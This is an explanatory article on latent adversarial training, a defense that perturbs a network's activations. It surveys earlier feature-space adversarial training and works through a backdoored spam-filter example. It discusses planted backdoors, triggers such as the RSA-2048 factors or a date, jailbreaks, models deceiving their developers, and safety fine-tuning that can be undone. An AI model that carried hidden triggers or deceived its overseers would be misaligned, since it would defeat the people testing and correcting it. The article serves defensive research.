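# Latent adversarial training: making models behave well when their internal activations are perturbed

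## What latent adversarial training is and why searching for bad inputs is not enough

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for making neural networks, including large language models, behave reliably in situations their developers did not foresee. During training, an automated procedure called the adversary searches for the most damaging changes to the numbers the network computes between input and output. The network then trains to give the desired output despite those changes. In ordinary adversarial training, developers instead look for inputs, such as prompts or images, that make the network fail, and train it on those. LAT is meant for failures whose triggering inputs nobody can find in advance.

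### Activations, layers and the failures at issue

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, or hidden states ("latent" is another word for hidden). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. Between any two layers, the residual stream at all positions contains everything the later layers will use.

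For a chosen layer, $f$ denotes all the computation up to that layer and $g$ all the computation after it. An input $x$ becomes the activations $f(x)$, and the model's output is $g(f(x))$. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the two parts as a feature extractor and a decoder. The split doesn't change the network, and choosing a different layer gives a different $f$ and $g$.

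Researchers hope that LAT will suppress several kinds of failure:

- A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model, together with a trigger that sets it off. An image classifier might label photographs correctly until a certain patch appears in the corner, and then label everything a goldfish. Some papers say "trojan".
- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. A model may turn down a request for bomb-making instructions in English and answer the same request in a rarely used language.
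- Unlearning is training a model to lose specified knowledge, for instance how to grow a dangerous virus. It has failed if a little further training brings the knowledge back.
- A proxy goal is a goal that differs from the one the developers intended but produces the same behavior in training. Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels to front doors, and every door on the training streets happens to be red. A robot that heads for doors and a robot that heads for red things will act alike until one of them meets a red car.

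Ordinary testing can miss all of these, because the model does what its developers want on every input they try.

### The min-max problem

Training adjusts a network's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to reduce a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as the output departs from the desired output $y$. Adversarial training adds an opponent that tries to push the loss up. For training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ the problem is

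$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

In the inner part, the adversary looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that most raises the loss on each example, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on its size. Without the limit, it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the model would be right to stop answering "cat". The outer part then changes $\theta$ to lower the loss on those worst cases.

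The usual way to solve the inner part is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ gives the direction in which a small change to $\delta$ raises the loss fastest. PGD takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, checks whether $\delta$ has grown past the limit, shrinks it back if so, and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}\big), \qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

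The projection is the step that shrinks $\delta$. If the limit is 6 and a step leaves $\delta$ with length 8, PGD multiplies every entry by 0.75. (The standard name includes "descent" even though the adversary is increasing the loss here.) The formula is for Euclidean length, and other ways of measuring size need a different projection. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses typical settings for a language model, with 16 PGD steps for each attack and a limit of 6 on the length of $\delta$.

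Any change to $\theta$ also changes which perturbation is the worst one, so it is not obvious that alternating between attack and training should work. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) justifies the procedure with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. So one can find $\delta$, hold it fixed, and train on the perturbed example in the normal way. The theorem assumes an exact maximum, and PGD guarantees only an approximate one, so the practical support comes from experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

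LAT changes one thing. In the version that Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, set beside the ordinary one, the perturbation moves from the input to the activations:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The input stays unchanged, $f$ runs normally, the adversary adds $\delta_i$ to the result, and $g$ has to produce the right output from the altered activations. PGD can find $\delta_i$ as before. The attack in this formula is untargeted, meaning it raises the loss on the desired output without specifying what the model should do instead. A targeted attack pushes the model toward a particular unwanted output.

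Perturbing activations instead of inputs also has a practical advantage for language models. Text consists of separate tokens, and no token is 3% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so an adversary cannot follow gradients directly from one prompt to a worse one. It has to try substitutions, which is slow. Activations vary continuously, so an adversary can use gradients to change them directly. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents LAT mainly as a way to avoid the slow search over tokens. Perturbing the token embeddings would avoid it too, and researchers have trained models that way. The reason to perturb deeper layers is a different problem, which saving computation would not solve.

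### An input that nobody can construct

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) recounts an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a hypothetical model behaves perfectly unless its input contains the two factors of RSA-2048, in which case it does something terrible. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes. It is 2,048 binary digits long and became well known through a public factoring contest.

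The model can easily check for its trigger by multiplying the two candidate numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048. Constructing the trigger requires finding the factors of RSA-2048. It is easier to multiply 83 by 97 than to find the factors of 8,051, and for a number the size of RSA-2048, no known method can find them in a feasible time on existing computers. An adversary that searches over inputs will therefore never find the trigger during training, even with complete information about how the model works. But somebody may well publish the factors one day, and a deployed model could then encounter them.

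The example still holds, although larger RSA numbers have now been factored. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unfactored on 1 December 2026, when the public record was 896 bits. The site extrapolates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the record number with the best classical method. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher set that record using the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents also cut the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys in November, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure.

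Hubinger treats this trigger as one example of a large class of conditions that are easier to check than to bring about. Nobody expects a real model to have this particular one. People might not even know whether a condition can be met, in which case an adversary could not prove that a bad input exists. A more ordinary trigger is the date. A model trained on web text could behave differently once its input shows that the training period is over. This trigger is easier to test for because a tester can put a false date in a prompt, but the tester has to think of doing so, and future events are hard to fake in detail.

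In practice, there are too many possible inputs to search them all. Casper and colleagues argue that the failures developers search for tend to differ from those deployed models exhibit, and that adversarial training against one kind of failure often does not protect against another. They cite work by Ziegler and colleagues on text classifiers that stayed somewhat vulnerable even to the attack method used in their training. A backdoor trigger can be any feature of an input. Jailbreakers have used invented personas, encoded prompts and pictures drawn in text characters, and a developer who had trained against personas would have had little reason to try the pictures.

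### From Christiano's relaxed adversary to Jermyn's Surgeon

Christiano responded by making the adversary's job easier, letting it describe a bad input instead of producing one. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger turned this into a training penalty that depends on how likely the described situation is to arise in deployment and how likely the model is to misbehave in it.

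The approach, relaxed adversarial training, avoids the factoring problem but raises another, which is how to judge what the model would do on an input that no one can show it. Hubinger proposed giving that task to a strengthened version of the model itself, with humans closely involved at first, and concluded that much would depend on transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a network. In 2019 this was a research agenda, and no one could run it as a procedure.

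*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) made a more concrete proposal and gave the technique its name in this setting, though researchers working on image classifiers had already perturbed hidden layers for other reasons. The model in training is called the Agent, and an adversary called the Surgeon has access to its activations. In each training cycle, the Agent processes an input and produces activations and an output. The Surgeon uses these to search for a change $\delta$ to the activations, such as adding 5 to one neuron, that raises the Agent's loss. The training procedure then updates the Agent to do better despite the change. This is the same min-max problem as before, with $\delta$ held constant during the outer step.

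The Surgeon does not need to be intelligent. Jermyn suggests that it could follow the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation, as PGD does, or try random changes and keep the harmful ones. The post compares it to a fuzzer, a program that feeds junk to other software until something breaks, except that the Surgeon can write to the software's memory. A crude Surgeon may also be safer, because a large neural network in that role might have bad goals of its own and train them into the Agent.

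The model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 must check for them somewhere between its input and its output, and the result of that check has to reach the part of the network that produces the bad behavior. Jermyn pictures this check as a switch. The Surgeon only has to find the switch and flip it, which doesn't require factoring anything. The bad behavior then appears in training, the loss rises sharply, and the update can correct the behavior. Jermyn also compares the Surgeon's changes to "intrusive thoughts". The input is harmless, but the idea of harming someone appears in the activations anyway, and the Agent learns not to act on it.

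A reader of the post raised a good objection to limiting the Surgeon to small changes in each activation. Suppose a single activation records whether the factors are present, and the bad behavior starts only when that activation becomes very large. The Surgeon cannot make it large enough directly. It would have to find a combination of small changes to earlier activations that does so, and that search could be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon can make one large change or many small ones. A limit on the Euclidean length of $\delta$ allows this, since all of $\varepsilon$ may go into a single entry, but it still fails if the activation must change by more than $\varepsilon$. A Surgeon with no limits always wins and teaches the Agent nothing, so Jermyn's scheme depends on restricting it sensibly. Jermyn also thought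 that LAT would come too late for a model that had already learned to deceive its developers thoroughly.

### Perturbations as stand-ins for unknown inputs

Casper and colleagues use LAT to help models cope with inputs nobody anticipated, including backdoor triggers, new jailbreaks and rare accidents. The perturbations stand in for the effects that such inputs would have inside the network. The defense is not meant to protect against an attacker with access to the activations, whom the paper's threat model excludes. Casper and colleagues therefore test trained models on ordinary data, on types of input attack that were not used in training, and on backdoors they planted beforehand.

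A line of algebra makes the reasoning precise. Let $x'$ be a bad input that nobody has found, and let $x$ be a training input of the same length with the same desired output $y$, say a refusal. Inside the network the two differ by $\delta^* = f(x') - f(x)$. If that difference is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it is one of the perturbations open to the adversary, and so

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x')),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big).$$

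LAT lowers the right-hand side, which bounds the loss on $x'$ even though $x'$ never appeared in training. This guarantee requires $x'$ to lie within $\varepsilon$ of a training example and PGD to come close to the true maximum. With real language models, nobody can check either condition for an input they haven't found.

The same inequality holds for ordinary adversarial training if one measures the distance between the inputs themselves. So the case for LAT depends on the hypothesis that inputs that look nothing alike as text but cause the same failure are closer together in the activations. Casper and colleagues expect this because a network's representations become more compressed, abstract and structured around the concepts it uses as information moves through it. For example, a harmful request in English and its translation share almost no tokens, but if the model understands both,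 some layer should represent them in similar ways.

Many activation patterns do not correspond to any input, so an adversary that can choose freely among them will sometimes produce states that the model could never reach in use. Casper and colleagues think the method is promising because of this freedom, which lets the adversary cover failures that the developers have not identified. But the model may also be trained to withstand conditions that cannot occur, which could worsen its performance on real inputs. How the benefit compares with any loss in performance has to be measured by experiment.

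### Capabilities that fine-tuning leaves in place

The other motive for LAT comes from doubts about fine-tuning, the training that developers give a model after pretraining, often to make it safe. Fine-tuning rewards good outputs but may leave the mechanisms for bad outputs intact and unused.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers whose abilities they could control. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often certain letters, chiefly *a*, occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly one more time than *a*, so the model could take a shortcut by counting *a* as before and adding one.

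When pretraining had included little practice with b, the model learned the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call this addition a "wrapper", a small, localized change on top of an old capability. They tested whether the old capability was still there by deleting neurons from the fine-tuned model. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could also recover the count of a from the middle of the network. When they retrained the model on its original task, it regained the skill in fewer steps than a comparison model needed to learn it.

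Jain and colleagues repeated the test with language models that write short children's stories. The models had learned to include plot twists in pretraining, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop. Two of the resulting models put a twist in only 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. They then trained all of the models on twists. After 30 steps, the two fine-tuned models included twists in 44% and 56% of their stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 81% and 69%, and 44% for the control. Before this retraining, a reader could not have told from the frequency of twists which models still had the skill.

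These results come from small models on artificial tasks, and even there a higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation. For large language models, the wrapper is still a hypothesis, but some evidence supports it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers brought back unwanted behavior in large models by pruning them or fine-tuning them on a few examples. The hypothesis would also help explain why people keep finding jailbreaks. If safety training puts only a thin wrapper around a capability, a new kind of prompt just has to get past the wrapper to reach it.

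LAT can therefore also discourage a model from relying on suppression that is easy to undo. If a wrapper is small and local, a modest perturbation at the right layer should be able to cancel it and expose the capability underneath, much as deleting a few neurons did. Training against such perturbations penalizes the model for relying on that wrapper. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* similarly argues that robustness at the level of abstract representations can produce more persistent changes than training on inputs. But the LAT loss, like the ordinary fine-tuning loss, depends only on the model's outputs. A model could achieve a low loss either by losing the capability or by learning a wrapper that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can't cancel.

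## Earlier feature-space adversarial training in image and text classifiers

Between 2016 and 2021, before anyone tried the method on AI safety problems, researchers perturbed the hidden activations of image classifiers and the embeddings of text classifiers to improve accuracy, reduce the computation needed for training, or make image classifiers resist small pixel changes. These experiments gave the first evidence about which layers to perturb and how this affects clean performance (performance on ordinary inputs with no attack), though their accuracy figures are now out of date.

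Most of the image experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In the usual attack, the adversary can change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. An ordinary network misclassifies almost every photograph altered this way.

### Perturbing every layer at no extra cost

Adversarial training is expensive because the adversary needs gradient computations of its own. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, avoided this cost by reusing gradients that training produces anyway. After each batch of images, a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss at every layer. Their method stores the signs of these gradients and adds them, scaled by $\varepsilon$, to the activations of the next batch:

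$$r_c^{t+1} = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_c}\mathcal{L}^{t}\big), \qquad h_c^{t+1} \leftarrow h_c^{t+1} + \varepsilon\, r_c^{t+1}.$$

Here $t$ indexes the batches, $c$ indexes the blocks of layers, and $h_c$ is the activations at block $c$. The perturbations apply only during training.

Each image thus receives a perturbation meant for a different one. For example, the network might process a cat with a change that raised the loss on a truck. This was intentional, since gradients from another class tend to push the activations toward that class. Random shuffling is enough to keep the labels of successive batches from matching.

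These second-hand perturbations were surprisingly harmful. Adding them at every layer with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ reduced a normally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7%. A one-step attack on the pixels, computed for the image being attacked, reduced it only to 41.6%. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because the first changes every layer and the second changes only the input. But second-hand gradients had almost no effect when Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa applied them to the pixels alone. The directions that damage hidden layers therefore seem to be partly shared between images.

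Their main aim was regularization, keeping a network from fitting its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the method raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, from 56.1% to 59.2% on unperturbed images. They did not test the ImageNet network against attacks.

They tested robustness only on CIFAR-10, with one-step attacks on the pixels. Their layerwise method scored 91.2% on clean images, compared with 88.7% for ordinary one-step adversarial training. It was also ahead at the smallest attack size, 0.02, with 88.0% against 86.4%, but at 0.1 it fell behind, with 68.4% against 77.1%. Later work showed that one-step attacks are a poor test of robustness.

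### Weak layers inside robust networks

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) started with networks already trained on pixels with multi-step adversarial training. They called their method latent adversarial training, three years before Jermyn used the name for a safety proposal.

They first measured how far attacks on the pixels moved the activations at each layer, and set each layer's limit $\varepsilon$ in proportion to the average movement. They then ran PGD directly on the activations within that limit. The networks were less accurate under these attacks than under attacks on the pixels, so a network that resisted small changes to its input could still be vulnerable to changes in its activations.

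A short calculation explains how this can happen. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. With $f$ for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for the layers after it,

$$L_{g \circ f} \le L_g \, L_f.$$

If $f$ at most doubles a change and $g$ at most triples it, the whole network magnifies it by at most six. Making both parts less sensitive therefore lowers the bound for the whole network. But the whole network can be insensitive even when $g$ is sensitive, because $f$ may shrink changes before they reach $g$. Consistent with this, measurements near the test images showed that adversarial training had lowered the constant of the whole network, but they showed no such pattern in the later parts taken separately.

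Each step of their fine-tuning runs two attacks. PGD perturbs the pixels and gives one loss, then perturbs the activations at a chosen layer and gives another. The network trains on a weighted sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{input}} + (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}.$$

On CIFAR-10 the best weight $\omega$ was 0.2, which puts most of the emphasis on the hidden layer. Fine-tuning with this weight for two passes through the training data gave 53.0% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the pixels. Kumari and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting network for equally long with adversarial training on pixels, which gave 46.2%, and with random noise at the hidden layer, which gave 46.4%. Extra training and random noise therefore don't explain the improvement.

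Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher with the latent method (87.8%) than with more pixel training (87.3%). But on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine larger ones, clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.9%, while accuracy under attack rose from 16.0% to 20.1%.

The 53.0% figure is best treated as an upper estimate, since a better attack might find errors that PGD missed. Kumari and colleagues also tried several attacks that don't use the network's gradients, and their network again did better than the comparison network. But their work predates AutoAttack, a stronger test that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The advantage could change under AutoAttack, because the two networks might lose different amounts of accuracy.

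The same group also used the fragile layers to attack images. They first found a harmful change to the activations, then searched for a small change to the pixels that would reproduce it. On MNIST's handwritten digits, this attack reduced a robust network's accuracy to 90.8%, compared with 92.5% for 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks were about equally effective. At least some harmful activation patterns are therefore close to ones that real inputs can produce. However, the attack worked best with the first or second layer, and a chosen pattern is probably harder to reproduce deeper in the network.

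### Making one-step training reliable

Multi-step attacks made adversarial training several times slower than normal training, so researchers tried to use only one step. A one-step attack moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient. This works if the loss rises roughly linearly over that distance. During training, however, the loss can become so sharply curved that the single step produces a harmless perturbation even though damaging ones exist nearby. The network then does well against the attack it trains on but has no defense against a better one. This failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, can begin within a single pass through the data.

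Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, prevented it by perturbing hidden layers as well. One backward pass through a batch gives the gradients at the pixels and at the chosen hidden layers, and each of these layers $k$ gets the perturbation

$$\delta_k = \eta_k\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k}\mathcal{L}\big),$$

where $\eta_k$ sets its size. The network processes the same batch again with all of these perturbations in place and trains on the resulting loss. Unlike the gradients in the layerwise method, these belong to the right images.

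For small perturbations, the loss that the network trains on is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} + \sum_k \eta_k \,\big\|\nabla_{h_k}\mathcal{L}\big\|_1,$$

where the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If the gradient at some layer is $(3, -2)$ and $\eta_k$ is 0.1, the perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1)$ and raises the loss by about 0.5, which is 0.1 times 5. Training against the perturbations therefore penalizes large gradients at the hidden layers. Park and Lee argue that this keeps the loss close to a straight line, as the one-step attack requires.

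They tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their main results on CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 on each color value, were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD on pixels | 84.9% | 48.7% | 383 minutes |
| One step on pixels | 87.4% | 0.0% | 101 minutes |
| One step on pixels and two early hidden layers | 85.9% | 44.6% | 105 minutes |

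Training with latent perturbations kept most of the robustness of seven-step training in little more than a quarter of the time. On the other two datasets, it also came within about three points of seven-step training under AutoAttack. These robustness figures are the most reliable of the three image studies because the original evaluation included AutoAttack. Weaker tests can overstate robustness, as when the seven-step network scored 51.6% under a strong version of PGD, three points more than under AutoAttack. One-step training failed completely, which is also a reason to distrust the robustness figures of Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, who attacked their networks with only one step.

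Whether the method worked depended on which layers it perturbed. When Park and Lee moved the hidden perturbations from two early groups of layers to two late ones, while still perturbing the pixels, clean accuracy was 84.6% but accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. Perturbing all four groups gave 43.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and lowered clean accuracy to 81.4%. They conjecture that it is best to make the loss more linear from an early layer onward, because the part of the network that starts there includes all the later layers.

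The guarantee behind LAT covers a bad input only if its activations lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of a training example. The early layers can magnify a tiny change to the pixels until it exceeds any limit set at a late layer, so training at a late layer may do nothing to stop the attack. This is one possible explanation for the late-layer result of zero, though Park and Lee did not test it.

### Why attacks on text moved to embeddings

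Because words are discrete, an adversary attacking a text classifier has to try substitutions instead of following gradients. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about a million ways to replace one word in a 20-word sentence. Many of these substitutions also change the correct answer, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the word embeddings instead. These are continuous, so one gradient computation gives a perturbation for the whole sentence. However, a perturbed embedding usually matches no word, and an attacker who can only type text has no access to the embeddings. They therefore said they intended the method only as regularization, not as a defense.

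Fixing the size of the perturbation leaves the model an easy way out. It can learn very large embeddings, so that a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ hardly matters. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalizing the embeddings to a fixed scale. They also used virtual adversarial training, in which the adversary tries to change the model's output without regard to the correct label. With $s$ for the embeddings of a text and $p$ for the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels, the added loss is

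$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s+\delta)\,\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This loss needs no labels, so the model can also train on unlabeled text.

On IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labeled and 50,000 unlabeled reviews for training, virtual adversarial training lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. With random noise instead of the adversarial perturbation, the error rate was 6.78%. In the original word embeddings, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", presumably because the two words occur in similar sentences. After virtual adversarial training, it was the 21st. On short Rotten Tomatoes snippets with few labeled examples, however, the method raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabeled text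 outweighed the loss on the correct labels.

### Embedding perturbations in BERT and RoBERTa

Three later methods brought the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained transformers that researchers could download and fine-tune for a task. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) runs several PGD steps on the embeddings. The backward pass at each step also gives the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the model once, as if it had trained on a larger batch containing every intermediate perturbation. It raised the smaller BERT model's score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

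Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, returned to penalizing any change in the output and added a separate term that limits how much each update changes the model's predictions. They tested it on eight GLUE tasks and several other datasets. On MNLI, the GLUE task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the smaller BERT model improved from 84.5% to 85.6%. Without the adversarial penalty it reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement on this task depended on the penalty.

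ALUM moved the penalty into pretraining, where a model learns to fill in missing words. Several words may fit the same gap, so a penalty that doesn't depend on the "correct" one suits this better. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) gave the larger RoBERTa model extra pretraining with this penalty. Its accuracy on ANLI, a harder version of the same sentence task, rose from 49.7% to 57.0%. Extra pretraining without the penalty did not improve results on two easier tasks.

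People wrote the ANLI examples to fool earlier models, so Liu and colleagues count the result as evidence of robustness. But the examples were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the ALUM model itself. In an experiment by Jin and colleagues that the ALUM paper cites, such a search cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8% by replacing a few words. Zhu and colleagues did search for weaknesses in FreeLB, but only among perturbations of the embeddings.

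Zhu and colleagues call an adversary that perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one that has to use real words. This is true only if the perturbation can be any size. SMART and ALUM limit the change in each entry of an embedding to 0.00001, which is far less than the difference between two words. A model that is robust to such small changes may still fail when a word is replaced with a synonym.

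In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) went one stage deeper and perturbed the attention scores, which set how much each word contributes to the classifier's decision. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. On short film reviews, adversarial training raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, from 79.3 to 82.2. Random noise on the attention scores gave 81.9, so choosing the perturbations adversarially added little to the score. Adversarial training did make the attention scores easier to interpret, raising their correlation with a separate, gradient-based measure of word importance from 0.65 to 0.88, whereas noise lowered it to 0.53. They did not test the trained models against attacks.

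### What carried over to AI safety

One of the two findings that carried over is that perturbing activations can raise clean accuracy, which mattered because training on perturbed pixels usually lowers it. Developers cannot count on this gain, though, because clean accuracy fell on Restricted ImageNet and Rotten Tomatoes. Casper and colleagues later looked for the same gain in their own ImageNet experiment.

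The choice of layer also matters, although the image studies disagree on which is best. Clean accuracy rose as Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa extended the perturbations to deeper layers. Kumari and colleagues found that robustness improved with depth and then declined near the output, while Park and Lee's method failed when they perturbed late layers. The studies had different aims, and Kumari and colleagues also kept a full multi-step attack on the pixels, so their method did not depend on the hidden perturbations alone. These results do not establish a general rule about depth, so a developer has to test the choice on each new model.

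Researchers later also used embedding perturbations to train chat models against jailbreaks. But the earlier classifiers had a simpler task, since each input had one correct label and the adversary only had to make the model less accurate or less consistent. None of these studies planted a backdoor and tried to remove it, or checked whether a suppressed ability would return after further training. Kumari and colleagues held back some attacks for testing, but these were small changes to pixels, like those used in training. The studies left untested whether perturbing activations could protect a model against a different and unforeseen kind of input.

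## Running the untargeted procedure and what it achieved

Casper and colleagues ran the tests the earlier studies had left out. They planted backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model, trained each model with untargeted LAT on clean data, and measured how much of each backdoor remained. They also tested the two classifiers against kinds of attack the training had not covered. LAT usually did better than adversarial training that perturbed pixels or embeddings, by a wide margin on two of the image tests and by about 1% on text classification. On the chat model, the results depended on the dataset, and some training runs made the backdoors stronger.

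### One training step

Untargeted LAT needs a model, a set of inputs with their desired outputs, a layer to perturb and a limit $\varepsilon$. For each batch of examples, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the inputs through the network up to the chosen layer and store the activations $h = f(x)$.
2. Create a perturbation $\delta$ of the same shape as $h$, and set it to zero or to small random values.
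3. Pass $h + \delta$ through the rest of the network and use several steps of PGD to raise the loss on the desired output, keeping $\delta$ within $\varepsilon$. The model's weights do not change during this search.
4. Find the smallest and largest activations in the unperturbed batch, and clip $h + \delta$ to that range. If the largest is 7, any perturbed activation above 7 becomes 7.
5. Run the rest of the network on the clipped activations, compute the loss again, and update the weights to lower it, treating $\delta$ as a constant.

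The update in step 5 also changes the layers before the perturbation, because $h$ depends on them. Most of the extra computation comes from step 3, since every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the layers after the perturbation. If the chosen layer is the fourth of 32, each pass covers 28 layers.

Casper and colleagues added the clipping to keep attacks from pushing activations into ranges unrelated to the model's normal operation. They used one range for all neurons in the batch. Giving each neuron its own range could defeat the purpose of the method, as a small example shows.

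### A backdoor in a two-activation spam filter

Suppose a spam filter reduces each email to two activations, $h$. The first measures ordinary signs of spam, and the second is zero unless the email contains a secret phrase that an attacker planted while the filter was being built. The filter multiplies the activations by the weights $w = (1, -3)$ and adds the results to get a score $z = w \cdot h$. It blocks the email if $z$ is positive. For an email that is spam, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, which is small when the score is high.

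A typical spam email has activations $(2, 0)$. Its score is 2 and its loss is 0.127, so the filter catches it. If the spammer adds the secret phrase, the activations become $(2, 1)$, the score falls to $-1$, and the email gets through.

Further training on clean emails does little about this. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}\, h,$$

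which is $(-0.238, 0)$ for the clean email. The phrase's entry is zero because the phrase's activation is zero. Clean data never activates that feature, so no amount of clean data will change the weight of $-3$.

LAT with $\varepsilon = 1$ lets the adversary activate the feature without knowing the phrase. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to $w$, so the worst perturbation is

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2} = (-0.316,\ 0.949).$$

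With a step size of 1, PGD finds it in two steps. The first step gives $\delta$ a length of 0.38. The second would give it a length of 1.35, so the projection shrinks it to 1. The perturbed activations are $(1.684, 0.949)$, which lie inside the batch's range of 0 to 2, so clipping doesn't change them. The score is now $-1.16$ and the loss is 1.43.

Neither entry of the gradient is zero any longer. One update of the weights at a learning rate of 1, with everything before them left unchanged, has these effects:

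| | Weights | Score of clean spam (2, 0) | Score with the phrase (2, 1) | Score with a much stronger trigger (2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, −3) | 2 | −1 | −28 |
| One ordinary step | (1.24, −3) | 2.48 | −0.52 | −27.5 |
| One LAT step | (2.28, −2.28) | 4.57 | 2.29 | −18.2 |

After the LAT step, the filter blocks spam that contains the phrase, although no training email contained it. The email with the phrase is at a distance of exactly 1 from the clean one, so the adversary could have made that change.

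A trigger that moves the feature by 10 still works. The reason is that LAT has only weakened the phrase's connection to the score. The score of the email with the phrase rose by 3.29, and 2.57 of that came from giving more weight to ordinary signs of spam. Only 0.72 came from the change in the phrase's own weight. Before training, the phrase worked if its activation exceeded 0.67, and afterward the threshold is 2.0. Two more LAT steps would raise it to 2.4 and then 2.7, and progress slows as the loss shrinks. (Ordinary training could also outvote the phrase eventually, by raising the other weight, but it would leave the $-3$ in place.)

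The clipping range also matters in this example. The phrase's activation is always 0 on clean emails, so if each neuron had its own range, clipping would return this activation to 0 every time and the adversary could never expose the backdoor. Even with the shared range, clipping keeps the activation at or below 2 in this batch, however large $\varepsilon$ is.

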